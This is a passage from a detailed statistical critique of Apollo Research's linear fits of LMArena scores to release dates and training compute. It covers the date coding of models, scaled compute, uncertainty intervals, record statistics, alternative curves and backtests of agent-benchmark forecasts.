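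The first two dates in this table are for earlier products than the scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score is for a version that OpenAI named after 25 January 2024, but its date is 22 months earlier, before ChatGPT existed. GPT-4 Turbo's score is for the version of 9 April 2024, but its date is that of the first GPT-4 Turbo, five months earlier. Dating a model by the first release in its family is defensible if later versions are about as good as the first, but if OpenAI improved them, the date is too early for the score.

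Refitting the line shows how much depends on these two dates:

| Dates used | Frontier models | Slope (points a year) | R squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 7 | 77 | 0.96 |
| Only GPT-4 Turbo moved, to April 2024 | 8 | 78 | 0.98 |
| Only GPT-3.5 Turbo moved, to January 2024 | 6 | 67 | 0.74 |
| Both moved | 8 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Both moved, GPT-3.5 Turbo left out | 7 | 112 | 0.95 |

Changing the date of GPT-4 Turbo alone barely changes the fitted line. Claude 3 Opus, which the paper dates to 29 February 2024, four days before its release, becomes a record-setter with 1247 points. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is still the earliest point, and its date is so far from the others that it contributes three quarters of the sum in the denominator of the slope formula. Changing the date of GPT-3.5 Turbo alone removes it from the frontier, because GPT-4 Turbo, still dated to November 2023, then comes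 before it.

When both move, GPT-3.5 Turbo becomes the first model in the list and therefore counts as a frontier model by default, like Dolly in the other table. But in January 2024 it was a cheap, older model, and OpenAI had been selling GPT-4 for most of a year. Claude 3 Opus, released less than six weeks later, beats it by 141 points, and this jump at the start of the list raises the slope to 194.

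Neither table includes the first GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023. It scored 1204 in the June 2025 snapshot, and subtracting the offset of 17 gives about 1187 on the paper's scale. Adding it to the list and using each version's own date removes GPT-3.5 Turbo and gives a slope of 80 points a year, with an R squared of 0.94. This is probably the best of these estimates for the overall frontier between March 2023 and December 2024. The paper's slope of 77 is close, partly by luck, because its early point was a weaker model with a date that was much too early.

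The scores listed for GPT-4o and o1 probably belong to earlier versions. Assigning them to the first GPT-4o (May 2024) and o1-preview (September 2024) raises the slope from 80 to 91 in the list that includes GPT-4. Without GPT-4, the slope rises from 112 to 170 if GPT-3.5 Turbo is left out and from 194 to 298 if it stays in. The lists without GPT-4 cover less than a year, so moving a score by three months changes their slopes a lot.

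Much of the difference between the open-weight and proprietary slopes arises because open-weight models started lower and were catching up. In July 2023 Llama-2-70B was 94 points behind GPT-4, and in April 2024 Llama-3-70B became the first open-weight model in the table to pass GPT-4. By September 2024 Qwen2.5-72B was 47 points behind o1-mini, or 76 behind o1-preview if the score of 1335 really belongs to o1-preview. A slope that includes catching up overstates how fast the overall frontier moves, and it can't continue after the gap closes unless the leading models start improving faster too.

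The proprietary frontier also seems to have moved unevenly. It gained about 60 points in almost a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then 88 points in under ten months from Claude 3 Opus to o1, or in under seven months if the score belongs to o1-preview. Some of the early slowness may be due to the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also missing from the list. If it scored close to the April version, most of the early gain would fall in 2023.

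### Which line the paper's forecasts rest on

Readers can check which date line Apollo Research used for the paper's AI agent forecasts, because the agent table has everything needed to repeat both steps of the method, the straight line and the S-shaped curve.

For SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real faults in software, the best-fitting curve through the 14 models with arena scores is

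success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.0130 × (score − 1388)))

The curve gives a 50% success rate at a score of 1388, and each additional 100 points multiplies the odds of success by about 3.7. The line that rises 77 points a year reaches 1401 at the start of 2026, which corresponds to a 54% success rate. It reaches about 1557, which corresponds to 90%, in January 2028. Apollo Research forecast the same success rates for those dates for agents with a simple software setup.

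The match is equally close for Cybench, a computer-security test. A curve fitted to the 13 models with both Arena and Cybench scores, combined with the 77-point line, predicts a Cybench score of 55% in January 2026 and 90% around the start of June 2027. The published forecasts were 55% for January 2026 and 90% in June 2027.

All four forecasts match the 77-point line when it is fitted with the dates as they stand in the table, so they almost certainly use that line. The 159.42 line would instead have given 74% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 and 90% by July 2026. The two lines cross at about 1336 points at the end of February 2025, just as the paper came out, and then diverge by 83 points a year. Comparing new models with the 159.42 line therefore tests the paper's claim that scores rise linearly, but not the line used for its headline forecasts.

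The forecasts depend just as much on how release dates are coded. If both OpenAI versions have their own dates and GPT-3.5 Turbo stays in, the same procedure forecasts 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 instead of 54%, a difference of 36 percentage points from two dates in a table of 17 models. The higher forecast is no better founded, because it treats GPT-3.5 Turbo as the frontier of January 2024.

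### Proprietary models were already above the 159.42 line

The 159.42 line was too low for the leading proprietary models even in the period it was fitted to. With each version's own date, the comparison looks like this:

| Model | Released | Score | 159.42 line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1247 | 1179 | +68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 1256 | 1194 | +62 |
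| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1268 | 1226 | +42 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 1274 | 1238 | +36 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1285 | 1246 | +39 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 1306 | 1262 | +44 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1335 | 1304 | +31 |

The first GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 1187, which was about 164 points above the line. Llama 3.1 405B, the best open-weight model, was released in July 2024 and was also above the line, by 28 points.

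The differences in the table shrink over the year, as they would if open-weight models were catching up. But the last GPT-4o and o1 figures are doubtful for the reason given above. If those scores belong to the first GPT-4o and o1-preview, the two models were 76 and 73 points above the line, and the lead of the best proprietary models hardly changed between March and September 2024.

Either way, a proprietary model released in 2025 could score 30 to 75 points above the 159.42 line without any change in the pace of progress. *What is LMArena actually measuring* treats such differences as a sign that scores had begun to rise faster than expected, and considers whether models had become more persuasive rather than more capable. Anyone looking for such a cause first has to subtract the lead that proprietary models already had when the line was fitted.

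## Fitting the line to training compute

Release date is a proxy for everything developers have improved by then, including the amount of compute they use for training. In Apollo Research's table of open-weight models, ten times the compute goes with about 55 more arena points. At equal compute, scores rose by roughly 100 points a year, so growth in compute explains only part of the release-date slope. These two figures, and all the slopes below in arena points, are calculated from that table.

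### Why scores might follow the logarithm of compute

The Bradley–Terry model can also express strength as a positive number S, so that model A beats model B with probability S_A / (S_A + S_B). The arena score is the logarithm of that number:

score = 400 × log10(S) + constant

Suppose strength grows as a power of training compute C, so that S is proportional to C^k. Then

score = 400k × log10(C) + constant

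The line fitted to training compute has a slope of 400 × k Arena points per tenfold increase in compute, where k is a constant. Under this fit, the odds that model A beats model B are (C_A / C_B)^k, where C_A and C_B are the amounts of compute used to train them, so the odds depend only on the ratio of the two amounts.

The algebra doesn't show that strength is a power of compute. The best evidence for that comes from board games, where researchers can hold almost everything else constant. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. All of them used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. On every board size from 3×3 to 9×9, the best achievable score rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Neumann and Gros (2022), in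 *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, pointed out that such a line means playing strength follows a power law in compute. They measured k = 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago.

| Setting | Points per tenfold compute | k | Expected share of wins with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Open-weight language models on Arena | about 55 | 0.14 | 52% |

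Jones offered a toy model of why compute might work this way. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute then wins two thirds of the time, which corresponds to k = 1. Jones thought the resemblance to Hex might be a coincidence, and the much lower values of k in the other games suggest that no single value applies to every game.

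In all three games, the line ended when the programs reached perfect play. In Hex, it was also flat at the start, where extra compute brought no improvement over random moves. Arena has no perfect player to mark the top of its scale, so the board game results support fitting a straight line over some range of compute but can't show where it would end for language models.

### Estimating training compute

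Developers rarely publish the number of operations in a training run, but for many open-weight models they publish two numbers that are enough to estimate it. One is the number of parameters, N, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The other is the number of tokens of training text, D. The usual approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and about four work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama-3.1-70B has 70 billion parameters, and the table lists 15 trillion training tokens, so its training compute is about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

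N should count only the parameters the model uses for each token. Databricks's DBRX uses about 36 billion of its 132 billion, but the table lists all 132 billion, which overstates its compute almost fourfold.

Two models with the same compute can still differ in how well they use it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best division between parameters and data. They summarized the results in a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

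L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. For a given amount of training compute, loss is lowest at about 20 training tokens per parameter. That rule ignores the cost of running the model after training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers train small models on far more data than this because small models are cheap to run. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, was trained on 214 tokens per parameter.

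Scaled compute, the smallest amount of compute that would reach the same predicted loss, corrects for this. Apollo Research uses it for its compute fit. It takes three steps to calculate. The constants here come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

1. Find the part of the loss that training can reduce. For Llama-3.1-70B, the parameter term is 0.0815 and the data term 0.0316, which add up to 0.1131.
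2. Divide that sum in the cheapest way. At the optimum, the parameter term is β / (α + β) of the total, or 51%, and the data term is the rest. This gives 0.0580 and 0.0551.
3. Solve each term for N and D. The cheapest model with the same loss would have about 186 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data.

Its compute would be 6 × (1.86 × 10^11) × (3.27 × 10^12), or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 58% of the 6ND estimate for Meta's actual training run.

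Scaled compute depends on the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the original data from a chart and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues found by two other methods and used for their own model. With the original constants, the scaled compute of Llama-3.1-70B is 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The method of counting parameters matters much less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three definitions and found that the constants hardly changed.

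Using scaled compute also means assuming that models with the same predicted loss are equally good. That is doubtful for arena scores, which depend heavily on training done after a model has learned to predict text. Neumann and Gros found that even in board games, a network's test loss was a poor guide to how well it played.

### Slopes within model families

The simplest way to separate compute from time is to compare models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way and released at about the same time. The table has five suitable families:

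| Family | Smallest and largest model | Gain in score | Points per tenfold compute | Points per tenfold scaled compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B and 70B | 56 | 56 | 44 |
| Llama 3 | 8B and 70B | 54 | 57 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B and 70B | 72 | 76 | 50 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4B and 110B | 174 | 121 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 27B | 79 | 41 | 38 |

The slopes in the last column are lower because the correction is largest for small models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, and its scaled compute is 18% of its actual compute. The correction widens the compute gap between the small and large models in a family but doesn't change the score gap.

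Qwen1.5 stands out mainly because its smallest model, the 4B, is weak, scoring 82 points below the 7B model. From 7B to 110B, the slope is 77 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to that of Llama 3.1. The 110B model was also released about eleven weeks after the others, so some of its lead may come from later improvements.

Gemma 2's slope is probably low for a different reason. Google trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The small models' compute totals don't include the compute used to train the larger model, so the small models look unusually efficient.

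Llama-3.1-70B scores 154 points more than Llama-2-70B, which was released a year earlier with the same number of parameters. Meta increased the training data from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, which multiplied compute by 7.5 and scaled compute by 4.4. At the slopes of the three Llama families, that increase would add 49 to 67 points using actual compute, or 24 to 32 using scaled compute. That leaves 87 to 130 points for better data, better training methods and anything else that changed. The split is rough, because the family slopes show the effect of adding parameters, whereas Meta added data.

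Comparing two versions of a model is more direct because it doesn't require a fitted slope. The table lists the same number of parameters and tokens for Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, but the newer model, released three months later, scores 41 points higher. Google's update of Gemma 7B to version 1.1 changed the later stages of training and raised its score by 47 points within about six weeks, according to the table's dates. Each gain is nearly as large as the one that usually comes with ten times the compute.

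### Separating compute from time across families

A regression can estimate both effects at once:

score = a + b × release date in years + d × log10(compute)

Here b is the yearly gain at constant compute, and d is the gain per tenfold compute at a constant date. If log10(compute) grows by g a year, a line fitted to release dates alone has the slope

release-date slope = b + d × g

If compute grew at a steady rate, we could estimate only this sum from the data. With g = 1 and a release-date slope of 160, the fit would be equally good whether compute accounted for all 160 points or none of them. This is a problem for frontier models because developers tend to train each new flagship with more compute than the last.

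Compute grew unevenly among the nine record-setting open-weight models, so its effect can be roughly separated from that of other improvements. The correlation between their release dates and the logarithm of their scaled compute is 0.80. A line fitted to compute alone gives 123 points per tenfold increase, because this figure includes the effect of everything else that improved in those months. The joint regression reduces it to 43 points and gives 118 points a year at constant compute. Scaled compute grew about ninefold a year (g = 0.96), so of the release-date slope of 160 points a year, 118 come from other improvements and 42 from compute. Leaving out Vicuna, which has the wrong date in the table, gives 52 points per tenfold increase in compute and 117 points a year at constant compute.

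The full set of 38 open-weight models is a better test because it includes small models from every period. Their release dates and compute are almost uncorrelated (0.07).

| Models in the joint regression | Points a year at constant compute | Points per tenfold scaled compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nine record-setters | 118 | 43 |
| All 38 | 114 | 59 |
| All except Dolly | 94 | 55 |
| All except Dolly, with Vicuna's date corrected | 100 | 55 |

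With all 38 models, R squared is 0.70, compared with 0.33 for release date alone. The standard errors are about 20 points for the yearly gain and 9 for compute. They are probably too small, because several models are versions of the same underlying model and so are not independent. Using the correct parameter count for DBRX would add about 5 points to the compute slope.

The yearly gain is harder to interpret than the compute slope. It reflects better data and methods, but also open-weight developers adopting techniques that proprietary developers already used. It may therefore overstate how fast the best proprietary models improved at constant compute.

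### What Apollo Research's compute fit measures

Apollo Research did not fit its compute line to the nine models that set records over time. It applied the frontier rule to compute, excluding a model if another one scored higher with less scaled compute. By this rule, six models remain:

| Model | Scaled compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.3 × 10^21 | 1054 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.8 × 10^21 | 1140 |
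| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1190 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 8.5 × 10^23 | 1219 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1247 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1259 |

The least-squares line through them is

score = 1225 + 54.5 × (log10(scaled compute) − 24)

with an R squared of 0.91, which matches the lowest value that Apollo Research reports for its four lines. The original Hoffmann constants give almost the same slope, 55.5.

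According to the table, all six models came out between June and September 2024. Newer models scored higher at every level of compute, so no older models remain on the frontier. The slope of the line therefore mostly reflects differences between large and small models released within a few months of each other, not the rise in scores over the years. This largely separates the effect of compute from the effect of release date, and probably explains why the slope is so close to the one from the joint regression.

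The line fitted to training compute is also a poor tool for forecasting. Apollo Research cites an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. At 54.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, that growth would add only 22 points a year, less than a third of the 77 points a year in Apollo's release-date line for the leading models. A forecast from compute needs a second term for progress at constant compute, and in the joint regression that term is the larger of the two. In Apollo's backtest, forecasts that used compute to predict arena scores, and those scores to predict test results, had about twice the error of forecasts that started from release dates.

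The low end of the line is also doubtful. Meta and Google trained the three smallest models partly by distillation, so producing them took more compute than the table lists. Dropping Llama-3.2-1B alone reduces the slope to 41.

### How stable the relation has been in other data

Studies that use test results instead of human votes have also tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale, on which capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Like the comparison above, the study estimated the compute slope within Llama families, because compute and methods improve together across the field. It excluded distilled models.

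Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.30 would have come from better methods at constant compute. Better methods therefore account for just over half of the gain, compared with almost three quarters for the open-weight record-setters on Arena. The yearly gain at constant compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, mainly because the three Llama families have different slopes. Llama 3.1 has the lowest slope on their scale but the highest on Arena, and they could not explain the low slope. A compute slope from one measure of capability evidently doesn't carry over to another.

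Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a larger role. They ran a joint regression of 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with terms for compute, release period and developer. They attribute 80% to 90% of the leading models' performance to compute. But this result depends heavily on their compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published the model's size. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5 from Llama-2-70B to GPT-4.5. In the regression, extra compute contributed a rise of 2.9, which other factors partly offset. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, that contribution would fall to about 2.1. Their main conclusion still held when they removed all the models whose compute figures came from that outside source.

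Their data also cast doubt on using a single slope for compute. Among major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 for models with below-median compute but by only 0.47 for those above the median. The slope showed no significant change over time. Compute alone also predicts an individual model's performance poorly, because even among models from the same developer and period, the most compute-efficient tenth were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth.

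The best score that developers achieve with a given amount of compute seems more stable than the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. It fitted this limit to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. In four of six tests, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The exceptions were mathematics, where the limit kept rising, and, to a lesser extent, a test of following instructions. These checks used only models from July 2024 to March 2025. The limits also held fairly well for about 2,400 other models released between April 2024 and March 2026, with mathematics again the main exception.

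Arena scores probably behave more like the exceptions. Zhang and colleagues found that before developers trained models to be assistants, the models were already near the limit on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and following instructions, so the later training made a large difference on those two. Arena voters judge complete answers, which also depend on that training. This fits the gains of more than 40 points between versions of Llama and Gemma with the same listed compute.

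### What the compute figures leave out

None of the ten proprietary models with arena scores in Apollo's agent table has a disclosed parameter or token count, so outsiders can't apply the formula to them. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. That trend omits many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they lack compute estimates. At 55 arena points per tenfold increase, a threefold error in one model's compute shifts its predicted score by only 26 points. Systematic errors matter more. If analysts overestimate the compute of the newest models, the fitted slope will be too low.

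The formula also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It omits the compute developers later use for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Scaled compute omits this too, because the loss formula describes only pre-training. A model that leads because of reinforcement learning will therefore score above the compute line, and the difference will appear in the regression as progress at constant compute. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

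Reasoning models use extra compute on each answer. Jones found that such compute can substitute for training compute in the board game Hex, where a program with ten times the training compute reached the same score with about one fifteenth of the compute per game. A complete regression for language models would need another term for compute per answer, which developers also seldom publish. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models for this reason. The direct effect on arena scores may be modest. On the January 2026 leaderboard, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.5 led the ordinary one by 3 points, and that of Grok 4.1 led by 12. These comparisons don't capture what both versions may have gained from the same reinforcement learning.

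The capacity to use compute on answers is growing quickly. In a November 2026 finding, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. As developers shift more effort to reinforcement learning and longer answers, pre-training compute becomes a less complete measure of the compute they use to raise a model's score.

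## Testing whether a straight line is justified

The nine record-setting open-weight models are very strong evidence that arena scores rose between 2023 and late 2024, but much weaker evidence that the rise was linear, because curves that bend up, bend down or level off fit almost as well as a straight line. These curves give very different forecasts for 2026. Unless another source is named, the intervals, refits and alternative curves below are calculated from the paper's two data tables.

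### The case for a straight line

Apollo Research fitted four lines, relating each of two capability measures to release date and to scaled compute. One measure was the arena score. The other was the first principal component of scores on six standard tests, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. All four lines had an R squared of at least 0.91.

The four results are weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be, because all the lines are fitted to the same 38 models and the two measures of capability are correlated, with an R squared of 0.74.

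There are also reasons to expect a straight line. Arena scores have no maximum, and progress comes from many small improvements. If each improvement multiplies a model's odds of winning by a modest factor, it adds points to the model's Elo score. If improvements of similar size keep arriving at a similar rate, scores stay close to a straight line over time.

This argument assumes the steady rate it is meant to explain. One unusually large improvement, or a doubling of the effort to find improvements, would bend the line. The argument is still a reason to start with a straight line and replace it only when there is evidence for doing so.

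### How uncertain the slope is

The uncertainty of the nine-model slope takes three steps to calculate.

1. Find the typical size of a residual. The squared residuals sum to 2,887. Dividing by 7 (nine models minus the two numbers that define the line) and taking the square root gives 20.3 points.
2. Divide by the square root of the spread in dates, which is the denominator of the slope formula, 2.144. The result, 13.9 points a year, is the standard error of the slope.
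3. Multiply by 2.365, the value that Student's t distribution gives for a 95% interval with so few points. This gives 33.

The slope is therefore 160 points a year, with a 95% interval from 127 to 192. At the low end, the best model would win 67% of its comparisons with the best model from a year earlier, and 75% at the high end.

A forecast for a single new model is less certain than the slope, because the model will also have a residual of its own. The half-width of the prediction interval is

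2.365 × 20.3 × √(1 + 1/9 + (date − mean date)² / 2.144)

The 1 stands for the new model's scatter around the line, the 1/9 for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. Only the last term grows with distance. It adds little in September 2024, when the interval is ±55 points, but widens the interval to ±72 in August 2025 and ±104 at the start of November 2026. At 160 points a year, 104 points is about eight months of progress.

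The same calculation for the seven proprietary record-setters, using the paper's dates, gives a slope of 77 and an interval from 60 to 94.

| Release | Open-weight line | 95% prediction interval | Proprietary line | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1401 | 1329 to 1473 | 1370 | 1321 to 1418 |
| November 2026 | 1597 | 1493 to 1702 | 1464 | 1402 to 1526 |

The line for proprietary models has narrower intervals even though it is fitted to fewer points. This is mainly because GPT-3.5 Turbo is given a date much too early for the version that Arena scored, which reduces the estimated uncertainty in the slope. Leaving out that model and using each version's own date raises the slope from 77 to 112, with an interval from 83 to 140 that excludes the original estimate.

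### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The formulas assume that the residuals are independent, but developers build on each other's work. Five of the nine open-weight record-setters belong to Meta's Llama line or are fine-tuned versions of it, and two more are Qwen models from Alibaba. If one generation is unusually good for its date, its successors probably will be too.

If neighbouring residuals had a correlation of 0.4, the correct interval for the slope would be about 50% wider, or roughly 110 to 210. The measured correlation is −0.12, but nine points are too few to rule out 0.4.

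Errors in the data add uncertainty that the formulas do not include. Besides the wrong date for Vicuna, the table dates Dolly to the middle of 2023, while Epoch AI gives 11 April. Correcting both dates makes Dolly the first record-setter instead of Vicuna and raises the slope to 231, well above the earlier interval of 127 to 192. The new fit has an interval of 122 to 340.

The formulas also treat each arena score as exact. To account for such error in its own index, Epoch AI refits the trend to 500 resampled versions of the scores, then combines the uncertainty from all of them with the scatter around each line. Error in the scores matters less on Arena, where the margin of error for a model with many votes is a few points and the residuals are around 20.

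Apollo Research used 10,000 resampling draws to forecast AI agents' test results. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. This interval reflects how the forecast changes with the choice of models, but it assumes a straight line and so leaves out the uncertainty about the trend's shape.

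### Record-setters rise even when nothing improves

By definition, each record-setting model scores higher than the last, so a line fitted only to these models will slope upward even if the underlying scores have no trend.

A small simulation shows this, using the decimals of pi as random numbers. The first 38 pairs of digits (14, 15, 92, 65, 35 and so on) serve as the scores of 38 models released at equal intervals. A line fitted to all 38 scores slopes slightly downwards, but a line fitted only to the five record-setting scores (14, 15, 92, 93 and 97) rises, with an R squared of 0.52.

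The decimals that follow give nine more sets of 38. The ten sets have between two and seven records each, 3.9 on average. Three of them have only two records, and a line always fits two points perfectly. In the other seven, a line through the records has an R squared between 0.52 and 0.92, with a median of 0.59. A line through all 38 scores of a set without a trend has an average R squared of 1/37, or about 0.03.

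These values are still below the nine-model line's 0.95, but much of the remaining difference could come from the nine points being in rising order. The first nine pairs of decimals, sorted from lowest to highest and spaced evenly, give an R squared of 0.955. The next three groups of nine give 0.87, 0.96 and 0.98. Any nine sorted numbers normally give a high R squared, so a high value is very weak evidence that the trend is straight.

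The number of records is more informative. Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, review the theory. If scores are independent and have no trend, the newest of n models is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so it sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records among 38 models is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/38 = 4.2

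with a standard deviation of 1.6. The chance of nine or more is under 1%.

*Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) cites Ballerini and Resnick's result that, when scores trend upward, the chance of a record settles at a constant level instead of shrinking towards zero, provided that extreme scores are not too common. For one convenient distribution of scores, that level is 1 − e^(−c), where c is the average gain from one model to the next, relative to the scatter. For the open-weight models, c is about 0.09, which implies about six records among 38 models and a steady one-in-twelve chance that the next release sets another.

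Nine records are strong evidence against independent scores with no trend, but weak evidence against a random walk, in which each model starts from the previous one's level and then moves up or down by chance. Godrèche and colleagues explain that records in such strongly correlated series follow different rules from records in independent series. A random walk with no upward tendency averages about seven records in 38 steps, and nine would be unremarkable.

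Using all 38 models, without selection, is a better check for a trend. The fitted line rises by 123 points a year, with a 95% interval from 63 to 183. Without Dolly, by far the weakest model, it rises by 97 points a year, with an interval from 42 to 152. Scores clearly rose, but this kind of test still doesn't show the shape of the rise.

### Straight, bent or levelling off

The nine record-setters span 18 months, from March 2023 to September 2024. Here are four curves fitted to them:

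| Curve | R squared | Forecast for August 2025 | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 160 points a year | 0.950 | 1401 | 1597 |
| Line that slows from 233 to 149 points a year in July 2023 | 0.957 | 1387 | 1570 |
| Line that speeds up from 140 to 188 points a year in February 2024 | 0.954 | 1433 | 1664 |
| S-curve that levels off at 1500 | 0.947 | 1369 | 1452 |

The S-curve has an illustrative floor of 800 and ceiling of 1500. Its middle section is too nearly straight to distinguish from a line with this data. In August 2025 the two forecasts are still only 32 points apart, well within the prediction interval of ±72, but by November 2026 they differ by 145 points.

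The two bent lines change slope in opposite directions. Each fits slightly better than the straight line, as it must with two extra parameters (the date of the bend and the second slope). The Akaike information criterion (AIC), for which lower values are better, adjusts for this by adding a penalty for every parameter. The straight line's AIC is lower than those of the bent lines by 2.5 and 3.1. This is because it has fewer parameters, and a real bend could easily have gone unnoticed. For a bend in February 2024, the estimated change in slope is +48 points a year, with a 95% interval from −103 to +199. Nine data points are too few to rule out that the pace more than doubled that month or fell by more than half.

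Fitting a parabola leads to the same conclusion more clearly. The best fit has almost no curvature, but this doesn't prove that the trend is straight, because the interval for the curvature allows the slope to rise or fall by about 180 points per year each year. If the forecast allows for that, the prediction interval for November 2026 grows from ±104 to about ±720 points.

Much of the confidence in the forecast therefore comes from the decision to use a line. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why early data are so unhelpful about a later ceiling. In the standard S-curve, called the logistic curve, a quantity y grows at the rate

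k × (1 − y/L) × y

where k is the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and the ceiling has almost no effect on the data. With a slightly different formula, it has no effect at all until y reaches half of L, and then even endless perfect measurements of the early part would not reveal it.

Forecasters who fit an S-curve anyway tend to place the slowdown too close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 forecast that Covid infections worldwide would total about 14 million. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases. So the S-curve in the table is no better a forecast than the line. Choosing between them requires later data or an independent reason to expect a ceiling near a particular score.

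More data can partly settle whether a trend bends. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compared a straight line with a two-part line, each fitted to the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 17 record-setting models from a four-year period. The slope of the two-part line rose from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year. Its AIC was better than the straight line's by 5.2, and it also had the better AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets.

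The published AIC values imply that the straight line had an R squared of about 0.94 on those data. It would have passed the same check as the arena fit, even though the trend's slope had probably almost doubled. The date of the bend was uncertain even with 17 points, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. That is nearly the whole period the nine open-weight models cover.

Comparing forecasts is a more direct way to choose between curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each dataset, measured the errors on later models, then added one more model and repeated the procedure. It mainly compared errors over the following six months. On three of four measures of capability, curves that allowed for faster progress predicted better than one straight line, but several did about equally well, so the test did not settle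 the exact shape. On the fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the straight line predicted best.

None of the smooth curves in that comparison can level off, so it tested for acceleration much more than for a slowdown. Epoch AI also found that when developers release models more often, any list of record-setters gets more points per year, which alone can look like faster progress. To avoid this, it also ran the comparison on daily values interpolated between records.

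### How well the method predicted held-out models

Apollo Research ran backtests of this kind before it made its forecasts. It sorted the 38 open-weight models by release date and split them into four roughly equal parts. It then evaluated each method with an expanding window, fitting it to the first part and testing it on the second, then fitting it to the first two and testing it on the third, and finally fitting it to the first three and testing it on the fourth.

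The evaluation covered predictions of results on the six standard tests, not the arena forecasts. It used the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. An error of 0.08 means predictions typically missed by about 8 percentage points.

In the first round, each method started with the new models' actual arena score, compute, release date or principal component, and needed only an S-shaped curve to convert it into a test result. Apollo left the test it was trying to predict out of the principal component.

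| Measure used to predict test results | Error |
|---|---|
| First principal component of the other tests | 0.068 |
| Arena score | 0.080 |
| Scaled compute (logarithm) | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Arena scores did well here, even though they come from votes by members of the public on arbitrary requests. Release date did worst because this round included all the models, even the weak ones.

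Some of the error would have occurred with any method. In the table, Qwen2.5-72B, which has the highest Arena score in the group, scores 1% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while its predecessor scores 38%. The low score probably reflects the format of the model's answers more than its ability.

The second round tested complete forecasts, from release date or compute to test result, and counted only the errors on frontier models.

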